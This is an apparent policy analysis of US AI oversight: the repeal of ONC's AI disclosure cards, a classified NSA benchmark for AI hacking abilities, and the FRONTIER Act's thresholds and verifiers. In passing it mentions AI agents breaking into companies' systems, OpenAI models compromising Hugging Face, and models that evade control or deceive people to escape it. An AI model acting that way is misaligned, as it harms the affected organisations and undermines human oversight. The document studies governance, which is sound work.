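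The point about clinicians is probably right, since a doctor on shift has no time to read about training data. But a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety, because they could compare what a developer had promised with how the tool later performed. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement. It could have dropped the cards from clinicians' screens and required developers to send them to hospitals on request, which would have met much of the objection at a lower cost.

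ONC also had little time to see whether the cards were useful, because it released its proposal on December 22, 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect. Hospitals often keep software for many years, so few would have bought a new system and compared its performance with the card in that time.

The overlap with the FDA is only partial, because many decision-support tools fall outside its review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for those tools. A tool that misses sepsis equally often in every patient group might well satisfy that rule.

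The savings are also hard to judge. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, including the removal of 14 certification criteria, so it does not isolate the cost of the AI disclosures.

The comments may have had more effect on requirements other than the AI disclosures. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but it kept 20 of the 34. It still removed the AI disclosures. ONC presents HTI-5 as carrying out Trump's January 2025 deregulation order, which requires ten repeals for each new rule. That order gives an agency a reason to remove requirements even when most commenters want to keep them.

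Even so, the requirement will have stayed in the regulations for 707 days after Trump's inauguration, despite his administration's hostility to it, whereas the Commerce proposal lost its basis on the first day. Developers still had to comply for most of that period. Drummond Group, a company that certifies health software, warned them in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* not to remove anything in anticipation of the final rule.

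Technical progress did not prompt the removal, and ONC did not find that the 31 attributes had become the wrong ones to ask about. The rule was written so that it would rarely need updating, but it lasted only two years. Restoring the cards would now take another rulemaking, and in the meantime a hospital that wants the information has to negotiate for it in its contracts.

### A classified benchmark for hacking

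The White House avoided rulemaking altogether when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

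Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities exceed a threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, before the model reaches the public.

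The White House's voluntary AI testing framework was due on Saturday, August 1, 2026. On Monday, August 3, the White House said the framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

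The process took 62 days from the order to the announcement, compared with a median of 401 days for major rules. The comparison unfairly favors the framework, which is voluntary and so imposes no duty that anyone could challenge. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer can decline to take part, and one that takes part can release its model even if it does badly on the tests, unless some other law prevents it.

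The order is also narrower than the Commerce proposal. Its benchmark deals only with hacking, while the proposal's definition of a dual-use model covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that deceive people to escape human control. However, the proposal would have required developers only to report results from their own tests, not to let officials test anything. A government that runs its own benchmark doesn't have to trust the developer's choice of test.

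### One official as author and judge

In the main published criticism, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The government also hasn't published any criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that wants early access can't tell whether it qualifies.

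The order's wording is less clear than this suggests. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold for covered models, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult other officials. Taken literally, this means the director decides only the threshold. But the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model exceeds it, so the federation's reading seems likely in practice.

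The FAA and the nuclear regulator also combine the two roles, deciding both which standards to accept and whether a design or plant meets them. But those agencies publish their standards, so engineers can find mistakes and companies can go to court. The NSA director's two roles are more worrying because the benchmark is secret.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have staff with the necessary clearances and take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose benchmark they were checking. They would probably still catch technical faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

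The federation concedes that outside assessors would add time, but considers the delay manageable. Assessors could limit it by checking the benchmark between model releases instead of reviewing every result during the 30 days.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what a company does. This request seems easy to accept, because a list of qualifications for utilities or hospitals would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests for hacking.

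### How much needs to be secret

The argument for classifying the benchmark's test problems is strong. Besides the usual risk of leaked answers, a realistic hacking test might contain unfixed flaws in real software, and the NSA would help attackers by publishing them. Publishing even a precise threshold could reveal to a foreign government what American officials consider dangerous, and a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

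Secrecy also makes updating easy, and no other arrangement in the American cases allows changes as quickly. If the problems leak or stop working, the NSA can replace them the same day. It can also move the threshold as soon as it learns that weaker models are more dangerous than it thought.

But the NSA could use the same freedom to raise the threshold until no model was covered, perhaps because a developer or the White House wanted a quick release, and the public would have no way of knowing. An honest mistake could also go unnoticed for a long time. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, but developers are unlikely to report a mistake that makes their model look harmless.

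Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, is testing AI tools that help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's unclassified records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic recounts that these records showed Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, so the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 ÷ 38). A similar lawsuit over the NSA's benchmark would probably fail, because the public records law exempts properly classified information.

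The government could make the system easier to check without revealing any test problems. It could publish how many models it has tested and how many it has designated, along with the date of each change to the threshold. It could also ask experts with security clearances from outside the NSA to try to break the benchmark, and publish whether they succeeded. The order does not require the government to publish anything or report to Congress, though the intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for the figures in private.

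The framework is also as easy to abolish as it was to create. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, and a future president could revoke this one just as quickly, again without giving reasons. Developers who dislike the tests might wait for that to happen. Congress could prevent this by writing the testing program into a statute, as some pending bills would partly do, and letting the agency choose the test problems and set the threshold.

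## The FRONTIER Act: deadlines, reviews and thresholds for frontier AI rules

The FRONTIER Act is one of the most detailed AI oversight bills in Congress, and it includes provisions for keeping its rules current. It sets deadlines for the first rules and schedules for reviewing some of them, and it leaves the choice of tests to private organizations that the government would license. Those organizations could probably replace a broken test within days. But the computing threshold that determines which models the bill covers could take more than three and a half years to change, and officials could only raise it.

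In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a longer version of the bill as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against that provision, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the new bill. The sponsors cut the draft down to its core rules on the most advanced models and introduced the result as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

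### What the bill fixes and what it leaves open

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
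- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They must retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

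These provisions all concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

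A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules. How easily each part of the system could change depends on who controls it.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Congress | None |
| List of catastrophic risks | Congress | None |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Under Secretary, by rule | Every year |
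| Licensing of verifiers | Under Secretary, by rule | None |
| Test methods | Licensed verifiers | Under each verifier's own plan |
| Coverage thresholds | Under Secretary, by rule, but only upward | Every two years |

The list of dangers is harder to update than the tests. The bill omits harmful manipulation, for example, which the EU's code of practice covers. If evaluators found that models could manipulate people on a dangerous scale, the Under Secretary could not add manipulation to the definition, even when the office reviewed its rules.

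### Three rules in 180 days

Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to make every regulation under section 553, the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. It gives the office 180 days from enactment to finish three of them:

1. Minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
2. Rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers.
3. Criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new disclosures.

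This is less than half the 401-day median for a major rule, and the office would be starting a new program that powerful companies have reason to contest. It could publish interim final rules, but courts have generally been reluctant to accept a statutory deadline alone as good cause for skipping the proposal. The office would more likely miss the deadline, as agencies often do.

The office would also have to be set up first. The bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce choose who fills the role. It has no section establishing an office, authorizes no money, and grants no special power to hire technical experts. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only enough to pay for the register of developers. The June draft, by contrast, would have given CAISI the licensing job, authorized $100 million a year for 2027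 to 2029, and let the center pay critical experts above the usual government scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Congress could still provide the money in a separate spending bill, and the Commerce Department could lend staff. But the first rules would be due before a new office could do much hiring. Staff shortages delayed the FAA's reviews of small-airplane standards even though that agency already had engineers who knew the subject.

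A missed deadline would harm the framework requirement less than it would harm the verifiers. The bill itself lists what a framework must contain, including how a developer identifies dangerous abilities and decides whether to release a model. Large developers must publish a framework within a year of enactment, even if the Under Secretary has not finished the rule. This is a sensible precaution, because a slow rulemaking would leave the requirement less detailed but still in force.

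The duty to hire a verifier, by contrast, starts one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier that has room for clients. If the licensing rule came out on time and a verifier got its license the same day, very large developers would have to retain one about 18 months after enactment:

180 + 365 = 545 days ≈ 18 months

If the rule took 401 days, the wait would be 766 days, or about 25 months. The first regular assessment could take another six months, plus any time spent reviewing applications.

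States could not fill the gap during that wait. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the market for verifiers will take years to set up while the bill overrides state laws immediately. The objection is strong, and Congress could meet it by letting state auditing laws stand until the first verifiers are working, without changing the rest of the bill.

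After the first rules, the Under Secretary must review the framework requirements at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". An amendment that took 401 days would still be unfinished when the next review was due. This may not matter much if most reviews lead to no changes, which is plausible for general requirements such as securing a model's weights, but it would matter a great deal if the Under Secretary wrote a particular benchmark into the requirements.

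### Tests without a rulemaking

The bill tries to avoid that by letting the verifiers choose the tests. An organization applying for a license submits a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The plan must also explain how the organization will ensure these methods "keep pace" with changes in technology and in the companies that develop it. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

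A licensed verifier can apparently replace a test on its own, as long as it follows the updating method in its plan. The bill has no procedure for approving each change, and a verifier that departs from its plan loses its license only if the departure materially impairs its work. A verifier using SWE-bench Pro, for example, could have dropped it the day OpenAI reported the broken tasks.

The assessments also have short deadlines. A verifier must report to the government at least every six months. If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce a verifier's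 results.

The most unusual provision requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license on finding that the "evolution of technology" has made its methods obsolete. A verifier that let its tests become outdated could therefore lose its business, whereas an organization that did so under the other arrangements for updating standards mostly risked being ignored.

However, revocation is a drastic remedy for an outdated benchmark. Few organizations can test the most advanced models, and the progress that makes one verifier's tests obsolete will probably affect the others too. An official who revoked several licenses at once might leave the largest developers with nobody to assess them, and may therefore avoid making the finding. The bill does not require the office to check verifiers' methods on a schedule. But federal law generally gives a license holder notice and a chance to fix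 the problem before an agency revokes the license, so the threat of revocation may be enough to prompt an update.

Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. King thinks competition will reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and a verifier that does biased or shoddy work can lose its license. But reputation is a weaker incentive than King suggests, because a developer may also want a verifier whose tests are easy to pass, and it can identify one by asking verifiers for their methods before hiring. Verifiers would have little to fear from lawsuits, because the bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophes unless willful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

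The bill relies on the licensing rules to keep verifiers independent of the industry. The rules must include conflict-of-interest requirements and make verifiers disclose their funding. The section on yearly compliance audits bans paying auditors based on the result, but the section on verifiers does not, so the Under Secretary should add such a ban. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

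Two honest verifiers could still reach different conclusions because the standard is so general. They ask whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That question will not go out of date, but verifiers cannot answer it with a benchmark. One verifier might count large medical benefits that another considers speculative. ARI objects that developers, who profit from releasing a model, would make this judgment themselves when they decide to release it.

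In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this demand by making outside assessment mandatory for the largest developers and letting the government write minimum requirements, although the verifiers would still choose the tests.

The government could also publish test methods under the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, officials must apply them and write a technical assessment before ordering a longer suspension. The bill seems to assume these methods can change without a rulemaking, because it requires the Secretary to tell Congress about any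 changes twice a year. But it does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who publishes none has one less step to complete before acting.

### Forty-three months to change a threshold

The Under Secretary can raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule and must review them at least every two years. Each review ends with a public decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the office publishes the final rule.

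Suppose the office finishes a review on January 1, 2028, and leaves the thresholds alone. Soon afterward, cheaper chips let dozens of small companies train models above 10^26 operations, most of them harmless. If the office waits for its next scheduled review, it starts work on an increase on January 1, 2030. At the median pace it publishes the final rule on February 6, 2031, and the higher threshold takes effect on August 5:

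24 months + 13.2 months + 5.9 months ≈ 43 months

That is four months longer than the NRC took to make the 2021 boiler code binding. This timeline illustrates a slow case and is not a prediction. A contested rule could take longer than the median. More than half of the delay is the wait for the next review, which the office could avoid because two years is only the maximum interval between reviews. If it started work as soon as the problem appeared, the change would take about 19 months.

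This delay would hurt developers. The threshold can only go up, so every change releases companies from duties, and a slow change keeps harmless models under the rules for longer. That makes the 180-day delay odd, because agencies usually delay a rule to let companies prepare for it, and section 553 waives its own 30-day wait for rules that relieve a restriction. The delay would make much more sense if the Under Secretary could also lower the threshold and bring new developers under the rules.

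Only an act of Congress could lower the threshold, even though the bill's own criteria could support a lower one. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in hardware and algorithms. Better hardware makes a training run of 10^26 operations cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold so that it doesn't catch small companies, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let a developer reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by half every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about a twelfth as many after 43 months, or fewer than 10^25.

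An increase may also be hard to undo. If the office raised the threshold to 10^27 and then discovered that it had exempted dangerous models, developers could argue that returning to 10^26 would be a decrease, which the bill does not allow.

The section also has some simpler drafting errors. It cites definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 numbers them. The letters match the order of the definitions, so readers can work out which one is meant, but Congress should correct the references before developers have a reason to dispute which threshold the Under Secretary may change.

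### Models below the line

The threshold may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of the computing these models used had typically been too high.

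Whether the bill would miss those models depends on which operations Anthropic counted. The bill adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, can use a lot of computing. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

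8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The bill would count this as a frontier model, even though its original run alone was 20% below the threshold. If Anthropic's figures include every stage, the bill would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If the figures cover only the original runs, some of those models could still exceed the threshold.

The bill does not fully specify which computing counts toward a model's training total. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which need not involve any computing. That definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must submit a new report, but it does little to clarify which training work to add to the total. The bill also does not address the computing that other models use to generate training data. Two companies could therefore reach different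 totals for the same work, and a developer could use the definition to argue for the lower one.

Starting to train even one model above the threshold would make a company a frontier developer under the bill, even if most of its models were below it. But the main duties apply to frontier models. The company would not have to publish a report on a smaller model or apply its framework to it, even if that model was its most capable. The Secretary generally could not suspend the smaller model under the emergency section either, unless it descended from a model already under an order. Other agencies would keep any powers they have over it, because the section displaces other federal powers only for frontier models.

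King, who supports the bill, wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the computing threshold. This seems clearly right, because the 180-day delay would protect developers from sudden coverage, and the office would still have to take comments and justify the change in court.

King would also cover any model that scores high enough on one of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. That would catch a dangerous model even if it took little computing to train. But unless Congress exempted the list, the department would need a new rule every time it changed a benchmark, which would bring back the problem the verifiers were meant to solve. Developers would also have a reason to report low scores. A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it.

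King also points to a gap in the top tier. A company counts as very large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spent well over $10 billion on research before selling anything would not need a verifier. King would require a verifier for companies that exceed either threshold. Raising the thresholds could not close the gap, because it would only exempt more companies.

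### Why supporters want to pass it anyway

King mainly argues that the bill would keep working even if its numbers became outdated. Congress could later replace the computing threshold, or regulate something other than the model itself, without rebuilding the system of licenses and assessments. This is true, and it makes the bill better in this respect than a statute that named today's tests. But the argument depends on Congress amending the law, and Congress has left OSHA with exposure limits that mostly date from 1971.

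The redraft also won over some critics of the June version. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date while still asking for changes. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had considered the June version worse than no bill, but called the new one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". They were comparing the bill with earlier proposals and with having no federal requirement. That is a fair comparison for a legislator deciding how to vote, but it doesn't show that a new office could carry out the bill on time.

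### Other ways to keep the rules current

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would define coverage by what a model can do. Under the bill, a frontier model is one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A board at NIST would develop the evaluations used to decide what counts as a high level, and would reassess them periodically. Its members would come from government, AI companies and outside research, and would decide by majority vote.

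This would cover a capable model that used little computing power, and the board could respond to new evidence at its next meeting. But companies would be less certain whether the law applied to them, particularly since almost any powerful model "could be modified" to do something dangerous. If the board's evaluations determined in practice which developers had to comply, a court could treat them as rules that needed notice and comment, as one did with the EPA's PCB guidance. Congress could avoid that by stating which procedure the board should use.

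Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. Access is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill does not make release depend on finishing the tests, or require a developer to fix any problems found. Because a developer could still release its model on schedule, a mistake in the evaluations would do less damage than under a licensing system.

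Warner's bill also shows how dynamic references can stay current while static ones can become outdated. It defines some attacks on AI systems by citing a 2025 NIST report "or successor publication", so the definition would change when NIST replaced the report. It also directs the NSA to use resources provided under a section of President Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked 18 months before Warner announced the bill.

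Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would give NIST a larger role. Under the framework she released on October 7, the agency would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as risks evolve, and government and outside testers would examine the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text yet and may become more than one bill. The procedure for updating the standards is therefore undecided. Each update would need a rulemaking if the standards bind developers and the bill leaves section 553 in place. NIST could revise them faster if they stay voluntary, as its standards normally are, but making them mandatory would then require another law.

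A bipartisan group in the House has also started on a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on November 19. Because the bill is still an outline, the sponsors could include a threshold that can be raised or lowered and a budget for whoever has to maintain it.

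The White House has asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That objection may apply to the Under Secretary that Obernolte and Trahan propose, who would work inside an existing department but have new powers to write binding rules. According to King & Spalding, some AI companies prefer a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, which writes rules for American stockbrokers. Such a body could draw on the companies' experts and money. Its independence would depend on whether a federal agency had to approve its standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does for FINRA's rules. A private body that could bind competitors without such approval would face the same constitutional objection as the coal producers' power did in *Carter Coal*.

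Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim also worries that passing a weak law would forestall a stronger one. That concern applies to any bill with fixed thresholds, because legislators who have just passed an AI law may not want to amend it for several years.

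### State laws as a second source of updates

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department can recommend a lower threshold, which the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not adopt, but any update still needs a vote of the legislature.

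New York's RAISE Act relies more on an agency. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations. The office could update the rules without a new statute, but it would then face some of the same delays as a federal regulator.

The FRONTIER Act would largely close this route. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI systems and pass laws to protect children.

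Supporters argue that developers should not have to follow conflicting state rules about the same model. Such conflicts are a real burden, especially for audits, where several states could demand different reports on the same work. But states can also make up for outdated federal rules, as some did by keeping OSHA's 1989 exposure limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state that thought the 10^26 threshold was too high could not require safety disclosures for smaller models. The June draft limited its ban to three years, after which states could have acted again if federal rules had fallen behind. The new ban is narrower but permanent. Congress could keep the narrow ban but let it expire unless the Under Secretary had completed the required reviews.

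### Where the bills stand

The House has referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add requirements for containing models during testing, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. His request came after OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face. In late August, PolicyRisk still listed the bill's status as "introduced."

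Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, company executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. King & Spalding considered Warner's bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.
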